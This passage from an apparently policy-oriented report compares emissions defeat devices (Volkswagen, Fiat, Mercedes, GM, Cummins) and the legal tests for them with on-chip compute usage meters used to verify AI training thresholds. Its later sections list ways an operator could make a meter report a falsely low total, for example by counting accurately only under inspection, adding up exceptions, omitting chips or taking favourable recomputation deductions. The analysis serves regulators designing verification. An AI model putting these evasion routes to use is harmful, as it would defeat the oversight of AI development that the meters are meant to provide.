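Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the mechanism automatically and find out how widespread it was. They gathered *firmware images* (complete copies of a control unit's software) from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their engines. CurveDiff did not depend on the technical documents that enthusiasts also trade.

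CurveDiff analyses the code without running it. Volkswagen's check has to read two curves for the same time and compare both results with the distance covered. CurveDiff therefore finds every place where the code reads a curve and looks for pairs of readings that use the same time, come from different curves and feed into a single comparison. It then extracts the curves and checks whether a published test cycle would fit between them. Analysing an image took less than two minutes on average, which the researchers estimate is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

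In the paper's introduction, the researchers report analysing 926 images and finding a potential defeat device in 406. Their detailed results differ slightly. They ran the program on 963 images, and it finished 924, ran out of time on 20 and could not process 19. The 406 are 44% of the images it finished. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active. In the other 73, somebody had set every profile to impossible values, so that no journey could match one.

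Finding the monitor does not prove that it changed the emissions, so the researchers checked one possible effect, on recirculation. They found that the acoustic condition could influence recirculation in at least 268 of the 406 images, and in 247 of those the settings confirmed that it did. They examined other effects, such as those on injection, by hand in a few cases but did not count them.

The 44% can't be read as the share of Volkswagens that had a defeat device, because several images can belong to one model, a single image can run in thousands of cars, and the collection consisted of whatever the repair site and the enthusiasts had available. The researchers took most of the models' names from spare-parts websites, which can be wrong. They also could not be certain that the enthusiasts' documents were authentic, although the key parts matched the code.

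A more serious limitation is that CurveDiff detects only one known design. The researchers built it after studying Volkswagen's device by hand. It would miss a device that tested for something other than distance over time, and the researchers found one such device themselves.

### The timer in the Fiat 500X

The diesel Fiat 500X, a small SUV sold in Europe, uses the same family of control unit as the Volkswagens. Contag and colleagues found a timer in its firmware, but no acoustic condition or profiles.

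The car has a NOx trap like the one in Volkswagen's first American models. Its software has two sets of rules for when to clean the trap, which the technical document labels "homologation cycle" (homologation is the official approval of a vehicle for sale) and "real driving". Under the homologation rules, the software can start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine starts, and only until the car has used 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit is passed, only the real driving rules apply, and the engine cleans the trap less often. This saves fuel and spares the particulate filter, but increases NOx emissions.

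UC San Diego's account of the study, *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), describes 26 minutes and 40 seconds as roughly the length of many emissions tests. That is almost five minutes shorter than the American cycle and longer than the official European test at the time, which took about 20 minutes.

A timer is far simpler than a set of profiles. Like them, it errs on the side of cleaner running, because every journey starts that way, even a short trip to the shops. The carmaker loses some of the benefit on short trips, but the software contains no copy of a test cycle for an investigator to find. A timer is also easier to deny. In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test and no function that operated emission controls only during one. Both claims were compatible with its timer,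 which ran on every journey and detected nothing about a laboratory.

The researchers examined a single Fiat firmware image, which they bought from an enthusiast site that sold it as an unmodified original. Their main findings agreed with tests by Germany's vehicle authority, so they are unlikely to be the result of tampering. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published.

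### Bosch wrote the code and the carmaker set the values

Both carmakers bought their engine control units from Bosch, the German components company. Contag and colleagues found that Bosch built the hardware and developed the software, which the carmaker then adapted to each model by setting values such as a temperature limit, the length of a timer or the points on a curve. They found no evidence that a carmaker had written any of the code, and Bosch held the copyright in all the documents that described it. The researchers consider this strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them.

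The contracts between Bosch and its customers are not public, and the code cannot show what anyone at Bosch knew about its use. But some of the documents are hard to explain innocently. An engineer trying to control noise has little use for seven pairs of curves relating distance to time, and the Fiat document states that one set of rules is for the approval test.

Supplier and carmaker sometimes developed the software together. When the Justice Department announced a plea agreement with the engineering firm IAV, it said that IAV and its co-conspirator had worked together to design, test and implement the cheating software. Volkswagen's plea agreement includes employees of a Berlin engineering company, half owned by Volkswagen, among those who created the device used in the United States.

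The 73 images with disabled profiles contained the same kind of code as the 333 with active ones, and only the values showed which images could recognise a test. A reviewer who approved Bosch's code without seeing Volkswagen's values would have missed the difference. The firmware of an on-chip usage meter would probably have adjustable values too, so a verifier would need reference values for those settings as well as for the code.

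Bosch's involvement also meant that documents describing the software existed outside Volkswagen. Bosch had to explain to its customers what each value did, and the documents it produced leaked to enthusiasts and later helped the researchers understand the code. An operator that designs its own chips and writes its own firmware would still need internal documentation, but it would have no customer to send it to.

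## Other defeat devices and the dispute over what counts as one

Volkswagen's software compared each journey with stored copies of the test. Other manufacturers' products used much simpler signs, such as whether the air conditioning was on. Several of those manufacturers denied breaking any rule. Engineers adjust emission controls for many reasons, so the law has to distinguish forbidden adjustments from permitted ones. American, EU and English law now make this distinction in different ways, and anyone drafting a rule for usage meters would face the same choice.

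### Cadillacs with the climate control on

In the early 1990s some Cadillac owners complained that their cars stalled. General Motors responded with a new engine-control chip for its 4.9-litre V8, which gave the engine extra fuel whenever the climate control was on. The extra fuel burned incompletely and produced carbon monoxide. When the US Justice Department announced a settlement in November 1995, it put these emissions at up to 10 grams per mile, against a limit of 3.4. The cars had passed the official test because it was run with the climate control off.

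About 470,000 cars from model years 1991 to 1995 had the chip. The EPA reportedly noticed the problem during routine testing. GM agreed to a settlement worth about $45 million, including a recall, but disputed the government's reading of the rules. GM's engineers had a real fault to fix, and the chip did not detect tests. But because the chip responded to the climate-control switch, it still worked differently in the test than in much ordinary driving.

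### Truck engines on the highway

In October 1998 the Justice Department and EPA announced settlements with seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. The government alleged that software in about 1.3 million engines detected steady highway running and changed the timing of the fuel injection. This saved fuel but raised NOx to as much as three times the limit. The federal laboratory test included little sustained cruising, so EPA found the excess only when it looked at how the engines ran on the highway.

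The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties without admitting wrongdoing. Trucking firms choose engines partly for their fuel economy, so the software had a commercial purpose whether or not its designers had the emissions test in mind.

Cummins reached a second, much larger settlement over engines in Ram 2500 and 3500 pickup trucks. In December 2023 it agreed in principle to pay $1.675 billion, a record civil penalty under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department alleged that 630,000 trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, which let them emit more NOx in normal driving than in certification tests. Cummins had disclosed in April 2019 that it was reviewing its certification process after EPA and California's regulator raised questions about the 2019 trucks. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence of bad faith.

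The department also alleged that another 330,000 trucks, from model years 2019 to 2023, had emission control software that Cummins had not declared. For this allegation, the government did not have to show that the software was a defeat device.

### Chips that recognised a benchmark

Chip makers have faced similar accusations over benchmarks, standard programs that measure a chip's speed so that buyers can compare products. In May 2003 the website ExtremeTech examined Nvidia's graphics chips with a developer's version of the benchmark 3DMark03. The ordinary version showed each scene from a camera on a fixed path. When the tester used the developer's version to move the camera off that path, parts of the scene were missing. Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the chip, had skipped drawing the parts that would never be visible from the fixed path.

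Futuremark, the benchmark's publisher, found several places where the driver recognised 3DMark03. It released a patch that prevented this, and scores on some Nvidia products fell by as much as 24%. Futuremark first described Nvidia's methods as cheating. In June, after discussions with Nvidia, it withdrew the accusation and the two companies agreed to call the methods "application specific optimization", although the driver had not changed.

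Ten years later, the technology site AnandTech followed up a forum post by examining Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone, which used a Samsung-designed chip in some markets. That chip's graphics processor ran at 532 MHz in certain benchmarks and at no more than 480 MHz in other demanding programs. AnandTech found a list of benchmark names in the phone's software, along with the label "BenchmarkBooster". Samsung replied that other apps could also run at the higher speed and that it had not meant to exaggerate benchmark results.

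These cases are relevant to metering because chip makers' own software recognised particular workloads and treated them differently. In both cases, outsiders found this out by disguising the test or comparing it with similar programs. The cases involved advertising rather than regulation, however, and the software made the chips look faster, whereas a dishonest meter would make them look less used.

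### The American definition and its exceptions

US regulations start from the *auxiliary emission control device*. This is any element of design that senses something, such as temperature, speed or gear, in order to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Modern engines have many of them. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless it falls within one of four exceptions:

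1. the federal test substantially includes the conditions in which the device operates;
2. the vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident;
3. the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
4. the device is only for emergency vehicles, and keeps them from losing power or speed on an emergency call because of a problem with the emission controls.

This definition depends on effect and does not mention intent, so GM's chip could meet it even if GM's only aim was to stop cars stalling. The Clean Air Act, the statute behind the regulation, is less clear about intent. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* summarises it as prohibiting devices that "intentionally" circumvent emission standards, but the Act's wording also covers someone who should have known what a part was for.

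A manufacturer must list every auxiliary emission control device when it applies for permission to sell a model. It must state what each device senses and controls, justify any that makes the emission controls less effective, and explain why these are not defeat devices. EPA can challenge the justification before the cars go on sale. If a manufacturer leaves a device off the list, the cars it builds may differ from those that EPA certified, and the Act separately prohibits selling vehicles without a valid certificate.

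### The EU Court of Justice's broad reading

The EU definition, in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, uses almost the same words as the American one. It covers a design element that senses a parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls and that reduces their effectiveness in normal use. Lawyers have argued for years about whether "for the purpose of" means only that the device senses temperature in order to adjust a valve, or requires a purpose connected with the test.

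The Court of Justice first interpreted the definition in December 2020, in case C-693/18, which arose from a French criminal investigation into software that recognised the approval test. It ruled that such software is a defeat device even if the emission controls occasionally work just as well on the road. It also ruled that the exception for engine protection requires the manufacturer to show a risk of sudden damage, so preventing gradual wear or clogging is not enough. Under this reading, Volkswagen could not have excused its software by arguing that full exhaust recirculation wore out the filter.

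In July 2022 the court went further in case C-128/20, known as *GSMB Invest*. The software in that case allowed full exhaust recirculation only at outside temperatures between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres, an arrangement engineers call a *thermal window*. Although the software did not identify a test, the court held that it was a defeat device because European drivers regularly encounter colder weather and higher roads. The court added that a device could not qualify for the engine-protection exception if it had to operate for most of the year.

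### The English judgment of July 2026

The High Court in London took a narrower view in a case that about 1.6 million diesel owners had brought against carmakers. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, decided what counts as a defeat device and applied that interpretation to 20 sample vehicles. The owners alleged about 40 devices. They claimed that roughly seven of these detected when a car was being tested, but did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

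The owners argued that emission controls should work almost identically on and off the test, at temperatures from −15 to 40 °C. On that argument, a device that cut exhaust recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10 °C would have been unlawful. Cockerill thought it would also have meant that every car of that generation, or nearly every one, contained a prohibited device. Some manufacturers, by contrast, argued for so much freedom outside the test that, in her view, they would have come close to giving themselves "carte blanche".

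Under her own definition, a defeat device senses one or more features of the test, or of its boundaries, and its purpose is to make the controls work better when it senses a test. A thermal window that reduces recirculation in cold weather does not meet this definition just because the test takes place in a warm laboratory. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the test.

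The Court of Justice's 2020 ruling still binds English courts because it came two weeks before the Brexit transition period ended, but the later ruling in *GSMB Invest* does not. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she concluded that it rested on a factual error by the court that had referred the case and that its legal reasoning was flawed. A device that is illegal across the EU could therefore be lawful in Great Britain, as Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* points out.

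### Two devices that failed the purpose test

Cockerill found defeat devices in cars from two manufacturers. The first was in a Mercedes E-Class and controlled the temperature of the engine's coolant. Ordinarily a thermostat let the coolant warm to 95 °C before sending it through the radiator. The device lowered this threshold to 70 °C if a list of conditions held, including an outside temperature between 15 and 35 °C. A cooler engine could be expected to produce less NOx, and some of the software's cuts to exhaust recirculation applied only once the engine was warm.

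The device also had a timer. If the engine started between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the European test, the timer ran for between 1,300 and 1,600 seconds, while the test lasted 1,180 seconds. Mercedes pointed out that if the engine started at 20 °C, the device could stay on for seven minutes after the test ended, and that it responded to the same conditions in the same way on the road. But at 30 °C the timer ran only slightly longer than the test, and the device seldom operated in road trials.

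Mercedes's expert suggested that 70 °C was a "sweet spot" for reducing both NOx and soot. Cockerill was unconvinced, because no design document from the time gave that reason or explained the timer, and Mercedes had given the German vehicle authority a different explanation. In a document about removing the device, Mercedes wrote that the coolant would no longer stay at 70 °C during the test. Cockerill inferred the device's purpose from this evidence and from how closely its settings matched the test, but said she was not finding an intention to cheat.

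The second device was in older Peugeot and Citroën diesels and divided the main fuel injection into two. Its seven main conditions for operating coincided with the most demanding part of the test's motorway phase. On a road test, it operated for one second. Cockerill accepted that the device's primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but held that it was a defeat device because it was set up to give the greatest benefit during the test.

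Both findings make her purpose test less dependent on confessions than it first appears. A court can infer the purpose from the settings if they match the conditions of the emissions test closely enough and the manufacturer has no convincing alternative explanation.

### What a broader test would have changed

Because an appeal was likely, Cockerill also considered what she would have decided under a definition based on effect. Constable (2026) counted these alternative findings by manufacturer in a later ruling on the timetable, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*.

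| Manufacturer | Sample vehicles | Defeat device found | Alleged devices that a broader test would prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 4: E-Class, M-Class, C-Class, GLC | Coolant device, in the E-Class | 1 of 10 |
| Ford | 6: Focus, Fiesta, C-Max, Mondeo, two Transits | None | None listed |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 4: C4 Cactus, C4 Picasso, two Peugeot 2008s | Split injection, in the two older cars | 3 of 6 |
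| Renault | 3: two Capturs, one Trafic | None | 4 of 8 |
| Nissan | 3: Qashqais | None | 4 of 8 |

The owners' lawyers calculated that 12 of the 20 vehicles would have contained a prohibited device under the broader test, compared with three under the narrow one. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary, reports that every lead manufacturer's cars contained devices under the broader test, but Cockerill's detailed findings are more qualified about Ford. Cockerill found that some of Ford's temperature and pressure settings could have been defeat devices, but that the owners had not proved these settings made the emission controls less effective.

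Many allegations would have failed even under the broader test, partly because of how Cockerill defined normal driving. She limited it to temperatures of 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and 95% of the engine's range of speed and torque. Mercedes's cars, for example, reduced exhaust recirculation in thin air only above the altitude limit. The temperature range is open to dispute, since evidence before the court indicated that 70% of people in the EU experience temperatures below freezing on more than 35 days a year. A Mercedes working group chose a range of −14 to 36 °C in 2017, but Cockerill gave this no weight because it was a worldwide exercise with a different aim. The experts admitted that they lacked the driving data to give a definite answer.

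The effect was also difficult to measure, and even a broad definition can fail to catch a device if nobody can measure what it does. To switch off the Mercedes coolant device for a comparison, testers held the engine at 3,200 revolutions per minute for five seconds, which itself produced extra NOx. The device still seems to have come on for about two minutes. Cockerill decided by a very narrow margin that the tests had not proved a reduction in effectiveness. The coolant device therefore failed the purpose test but would have passed an effect test on the same evidence, which makes Constable's count of one prohibited device for Mercedes hard to explain.

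### Appeals and damages

The judgment covered only liability, and no owner had received damages under it by early October 2026. Cockerill decided that owners can sue a manufacturer for breaching the emissions regulation, although a defeat device does not automatically put the seller in breach of contract. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers.

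A trial on damages was due to begin on 26 October 2026. In August Constable postponed it for every manufacturer except Mercedes, which wanted to go ahead. Three Mercedes customers remain as test cases. The court has to decide how much less a car with a prohibited device was worth, and whether owners can also claim for distress. They want at least £500 each for distress.

On 8 October Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day, one of their law firms, says they intend to (*Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The narrow definition could still change.

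### Choosing a rule for usage meters

A legislature could prohibit any feature that makes a meter record a smaller share of a chip's operations in ordinary use than in a verifier's test. Or it could prohibit such a feature only if the designer meant the meter to behave differently when tested. The first rule follows the American definition and the EU court's reading, and the second follows Cockerill's.

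Suppose a designer saves space on a chip by building a meter that counts matrix multiplications exactly but ignores other arithmetic. The verifier tests it with matrix multiplications and finds no error. Suppose also that 4% of the operations in a real training run are of other kinds. The meter would then record the run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier as just under 10^25, and the developer would appear to be below the EU threshold. An effect-based rule would prohibit this meter even though the designer had made an ordinary engineering compromise. A purpose-based rule would allow it unless the verifier could show that the designer left out the other arithmetic to lower the total.

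Much of the evidence about the designer's purpose would be in the designer's own files. Mercedes spent £7 million finding and handing over more than 670,000 documents for the English trial, and the owners' lawyers put only about 150 of them before the court. None explained the coolant timer. Cockerill could infer its purpose because the test was public and the settings followed it closely. A verifier could make the same inference about a meter only with access to its firmware and settings. Inferring a purpose from an omission like the one in the example would be harder still, because there is no timer or temperature limit to compare with a test.

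An effect-based rule would in one respect be easier to apply to chips than to cars, because a verifier that chose the workload could calculate what the meter should read. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication follows from the size of the matrices, whereas a car's NOx emissions vary with the weather and from one test to the next. The verifier would still have to make sure that the chip could not distinguish the workload from ordinary use, or the result would apply only to the test.

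The case for a purpose requirement is also weaker for meters. The cars in the English case had to meet the emission limits only during the test, so higher emissions on the road did not in themselves breach the limits. A compute threshold applies to the actual training run, and a meter that undercounts gives the regulator a false figure whatever its designer intended. Intent could matter more in setting the penalty than in deciding whether the meter needs correcting.

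The American combination of a broad definition, narrow exceptions and compulsory disclosure would suit this problem better than a purpose test alone. The designer would have to declare and justify every condition in which the meter stops counting, counts less or estimates. An exception might cover, for instance, the moments before the meter's firmware has loaded or a shutdown to prevent damage. The designer in the example would declare the arithmetic missing from the count, and the regulator could add a correction to the total or demand a better counter.

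A firm that meant to deceive would leave the relevant feature off its disclosure list. But an auditor who later found an undeclared feature in the firmware would not have to prove why it was there, because the omission would itself be a breach. The US government alleged this kind of breach in the case of the 330,000 newer Ram trucks.

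## How a self-operated meter could give a false total

Even a designer that declared every exception could end up reporting too little computation. For an operator that designs its own chips, the total could be too low for any of five reasons:

1. The meter counts correctly when a verifier tests it and undercounts the rest of the time.
2. The conditions in which the meter may stop counting grow until they cover a significant share of the work.
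3. The operator interprets the counting rules in its own favour.
4. Some chips never enter the total.
5. The chip puts a genuine signature on a false number.

Only some of these ways of producing a false total require a dishonest designer. Any of them could bring the reported total for the run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips below the EU threshold, which the run exceeds by only 4%.

### What a signature proves

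To sign a usage report, a chip calculates a hash of the report and processes it with the chip's private key. A verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. The check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the report since the chip signed it. A valid signature therefore proves which key signed the report and that the report is unaltered.

A chip can produce a valid signature for a false total. Suppose each chip in the example has performed 1.04 × 10^21 operations, but its firmware gives the signing circuit a total of 0.93 × 10^21. The chip signs that total, and the signature passes every check. The verifier receives 10,000 validly signed reports that add up to 0.93 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

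Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the private key the main security problem for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Anyone with the key could also fake usage totals. But an operator that writes its own firmware does not need to steal the key, because the firmware determines what the key signs.

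The Volkswagen case is a partial match. EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued genuine certificates for the cars based on Volkswagen's false descriptions. CARB called these certificates "illegally obtained" in its January 2016 announcement, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Partial Consent Decree* (2016), the settlement over the 2.0-litre cars, Volkswagen admitted that it had left the software out of its applications and that the cars it built therefore differed materially from the ones it had described. However, regulators issued those certificates, whereas the operator's own chip would sign a usage report.

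### A meter that is accurate only under inspection

If a meter gave the right total for a workload the verifier had chosen, the verifier would know only that the meter can count correctly and did so that time. Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly on the test rollers but not on the road, are the direct precedent for a meter that is accurate only under inspection.

Volkswagen's diesels exceeded the NOx limit by so much on the road that anyone who measured the exhaust there could see that something was wrong, but a meter would need to miss only 3.6% of the operations in the example run. For a run ten times the threshold, it would have to miss at least 90%, and much cruder evidence, such as the number of chips in the building, might then contradict its total. This kind of deception is therefore most plausible for runs close to a threshold.

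A meter's designer would also have fewer excuses than a carmaker. Carmakers could point to real engineering problems, since cleaner exhaust wore out the particulate filter and General Motors had cars that stalled. Counting operations correctly doesn't harm a chip, so if an auditor found firmware that responded to signs of an inspection, it would be hard to think of an innocent engineering reason for it.

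### Exceptions that add up

A regulator that had excused a meter from counting during start-up and emergency shutdowns might later allow estimates while the chip recovers from an error or the firmware updates. If four such exceptions each covered 1% of the operations in the example run, the meter's total would be 0.995 × 10^25. Each exception could have a sound reason, and a regulator that approved them in different years might never have added them up.

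The diesel counterpart is the thermal window, which carmakers defended as engine protection even when it reduced exhaust recirculation in ordinary weather. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, later examined test data from European diesels in light of the EU Court of Justice's rulings. It concluded that many of their emission settings should now count as prohibited defeat devices, even in cars sold before the rulings. The English High Court has since taken a narrower view, so what is allowed remains in dispute years after the cars went on sale.

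A regulator of chip meters could avoid some of this by limiting the total share of operations that exceptions leave out, as well as reviewing the reason for each exception. The limit would have to be well below 3.6% to matter for a run like the one in the example.

### Chips that never enter the total

If the operator leaves 1,000 of its 10,000 chips off the list, the meters on the other 9,000 add up to 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP. Every meter is accurate and every signature is valid, so the verifier could notice the omission only by comparing the list with another source.

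An operator could report a false total without physically hiding any chips. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims its own data centre uses 80% of its computation for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. Under that claim, the example run would come to about 0.21 × 10^25 FLOP. They also consider a developer that presents one large run as a series of unrelated smaller ones. Ansari points out that regulators also have no independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

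An omission of 10% would fall within the European Commission's 30% error margin. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training has finished. A developer that knowingly left out 1,000 chips could hardly use that reason, but someone who saw only the final figure could not tell whether the error was deliberate. Providers must, however, document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an inspector could start with those records.

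A compute threshold applies to the total across chips, so each chip left out of the count lowers the reported total. This failure has no close match among the diesel cases. The NOx limit in the Volkswagen case applied to each car individually, so leaving one car out of the paperwork would not have made any other car look cleaner.

The meter's design affects whether it would reveal an unlisted chip. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. A simple counter on each chip would not show that some of those results came from an unlisted chip. FlexHEG's guarantee processors would log the unlisted chip's results as data from outside the cluster, and the operator would then have to explain their source.

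### Favourable readings of the counting rules

A firm can also report every chip but dispute what the law requires it to count. Carmakers made a similar argument about emissions. ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) notes that Volkswagen and other manufacturers accepted that some of their software was, or would be, illegal in the United States, but claimed that EU law allowed it. ICCT considered the differences between the U.S. and EU definitions of a defeat device immaterial.

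The Commission's rules also leave room for such arguments. A developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic training data if the data is private, but need not if the data is publicly accessible, because it may then be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this would let a developer reduce its total by publishing the data. A developer also doesn't have to count the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. The Commission does want all operations to count equally, whatever number format the chip uses, which leaves little room for argument on that point.

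Other definitions are much broader. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every computation that could have changed the model's output, including the preparation of data. This rule would remove many of the arguments over purpose, but the verifier would have to trace the model's whole history, including other companies' work. The meter's reading would be the same under either rule, but the developer could subtract a different amount from it.

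### Recomputation and the missing half

The largest deduction may be for work the chips do twice. In training, a model processes some data in a *forward pass*, which produces intermediate values called activations. In the *backward pass*, the chips use these to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This *activation recomputation* adds to the arithmetic the chips do.

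Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical operator that declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of heavy recomputation. This gap is a problem for what they call compute accounting, in which an operator adds up its declared and verified work to show that its chips had too little capacity left for a forbidden run. The unexplained 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be recomputation or other work.

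The Commission's guidelines do not require providers to count recomputation done to save memory, so the correct figure is 10^25. The operator's model would not exceed the threshold, which applies only above 10^25. A perfectly accurate meter would still read 1.5 × 10^25, and an honest developer would appear to have left out a third of its computation.

The gap in this example is larger than ordinary recomputation would produce. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes F operations, then:

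- a training step without recomputation takes F + 2F = 3F;
- a step that repeats the whole forward pass takes F + F + 2F = 4F.

Repeating every forward pass once therefore adds a third, which would raise 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^25. The paper also describes *selective* recomputation, which repeats only part of the attention calculation, the step that relates the tokens in a text to one another. When the number of tokens equals the number of entries in each of the model's internal vectors, the paper's formulas give an increase of just under 5%.

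Either amount would matter for the 10,000-chip run:

| Recomputation in the run | Meter reading (FLOP) | Total after the permitted deduction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Selective, adding about 5% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 0.99 × 10^25 |
| Every forward pass repeated once | 1.04 × 10^25 | 0.78 × 10^25 |

Only the run without recomputation exceeds the threshold. The meter can't distinguish the three runs, because a repeated multiplication is the same operation as the original. The size of the deduction therefore depends on what the developer tells the verifier about its training code.

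Two honest developers with identical runs could report totals on opposite sides of the threshold. Scher and Thiergart distinguish hardware utilisation, which covers everything a chip calculates, from model utilisation, which is based on the number of tokens the model processes. If the chips in the example repeat every forward pass, their hardware utilisation is 40% and their model utilisation is 30%. The Commission's formula uses the average utilisation of the chips without specifying which measure to use. Entering 40% would put the reported total above the threshold, while entering 30% would put it well below.

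The Commission's other method, based on parameters and training tokens, excludes recomputation, so a verifier could use it as a partial check on the deduction. If that method gave 0.78 × 10^25 and the meter read 1.04 × 10^25, repeating each forward pass once would account for the difference. If the meter read twice the estimate, recomputation alone would be a poor explanation. To mislead the verifier, the developer would have to falsify the parameter and token counts to fit the meter reading.

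### Whose instrument gives the reading

The comparison with Volkswagen is weakest on who built the instrument. Volkswagen cheated on tests that used analysers separate from the car. The analysers accurately measured the exhaust, which was clean during the test. Anyone with similar equipment could measure the same car in other conditions. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the regulators' investigation followed questions that researchers at West Virginia University had raised through independent analysis.

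A chip meter would be the regulated firm's own product. Outsiders have no separate device they could connect to a TPU to count its operations, and even the energy readings in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* come from a counter on the chip. Volkswagen had to change what the engine did to change the result, whereas a dishonest meter designer could change only the reported number and leave the chip's work alone. Falsifying the number wouldn't wear out any parts, so there would be no equivalent of the part failures that led Volkswagen's engineers to revise their software in 2012.

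Physical security would not solve this problem. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than resist every attack. That standard makes sense when an independent company has built the meter and the operator might interfere with it. But if the operator designed the meter to undercount, an intact seal would show only that nobody had altered it since.

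### On-board diagnostics as a closer precedent

A car's *on-board diagnostics*, which the manufacturer builds, monitor the emission equipment for faults. When they detect one, they store a code and turn on a warning light, and a mechanic or inspector reads the code with a scan tool. A self-designed chip meter is more like this arrangement than like a laboratory test, because the outsider depends on sensors and software that the manufacturer chose.

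CARB's notice of January 2016 listed 13 violations by Volkswagen, including failure to comply with the requirements for on-board diagnostics. In the consent decree, Volkswagen and the authorities agreed that there was no practical way to make the 2.0-litre cars meet the emission and diagnostic standards Volkswagen had certified them to, at least not without harming how the cars worked and causing an unacceptable delay.

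The U.S. Department of Justice and California therefore accepted a lower standard for repaired cars. In cars with an automatic gearbox, the diagnostics were supposed to detect a fault before emissions of NOx and organic gases exceeded 0.240 grams per mile. The decree allowed a limited number of monitors to miss that target: up to 12 in the first generation of cars, 9 in the second, and 3 or 7 in the third, depending on the gearbox. In first-generation automatics, two of the 12 could miss a fault until emissions had passed 0.480 grams per mile, but all 12 had to detect it by 0.720. Volkswagen also had to fit a second NOx sensor to third-generation cars by January 2020.

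These failures don't prove that Volkswagen programmed the diagnostics to give false reports. A monitor can miss a fault because the car lacks a suitable sensor, and the requirement for a second NOx sensor suggests that this was part of the problem. The diagnostics also looked for broken parts and did not add up the car's emissions, as a usage meter would add up usage. If the engine software deliberately reduces exhaust recirculation, a monitor that checks whether the valve follows the software's commands will find no fault.

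One diagnostic function mentioned in the decree comes closer to metering. The car must track and report "EI-AECDs", auxiliary emission control devices that increase emissions, so in effect it records its own exceptions. A chip could similarly record how many operations it performed while each permitted exception was active, which would help a regulator enforce a combined limit. But the decree would allow repaired cars up to six, seven or eight further shortcomings, depending on the generation, and it lists failure to keep this record as an example. It describes these shortcomings as the kind regulators typically find when they review new models, so manufacturers evidently had trouble meeting the diagnostic rules even without a scandal.

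The repairs also show that a built-in instrument can be hard to correct once the product is in use. If a chip's counter ignored some kinds of arithmetic, new firmware might not be able to add them to the count, and a regulator might have to accept an estimate until the operator replaced the chips.

In November 2015, after the scandal, California's regulator CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it was assessing all light- and medium-duty vehicles for unapproved auxiliary emission control devices. An earlier letter to manufacturers, quoted in a post in the online forum thread *Volkswagen Group Massive Emissions Fraud Scheme*, said that the screening might include special driving cycles as well as reading the on-board diagnostics. California could thus compare readings from the manufacturer's own instrument with other evidence instead of relying on them alone.

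### The case for trusting signed records

Signatures may deter false reports even if they can't prevent them. Once a chip signs a record, the operator can't revise the number to fit what an inspector, a former employee or a court later discovers. If the number proves false, the record shows which chip signed it.

Linked records, such as FlexHEG's logs of each chip's contribution, would be harder still to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes these logs as signed "receipts" that an auditor could trace from the finished model back to its random starting values. To hide part of the computation, a developer would have to alter many receipts and keep them consistent with one another.

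A verifier could also check such records without repeating all the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recalculating a random sample of an operator's inference records. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k randomly chosen records, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a probability of about 96%, and checking 32,000 makes detection almost certain. Training records would need their own checking method, but the same formula would apply.

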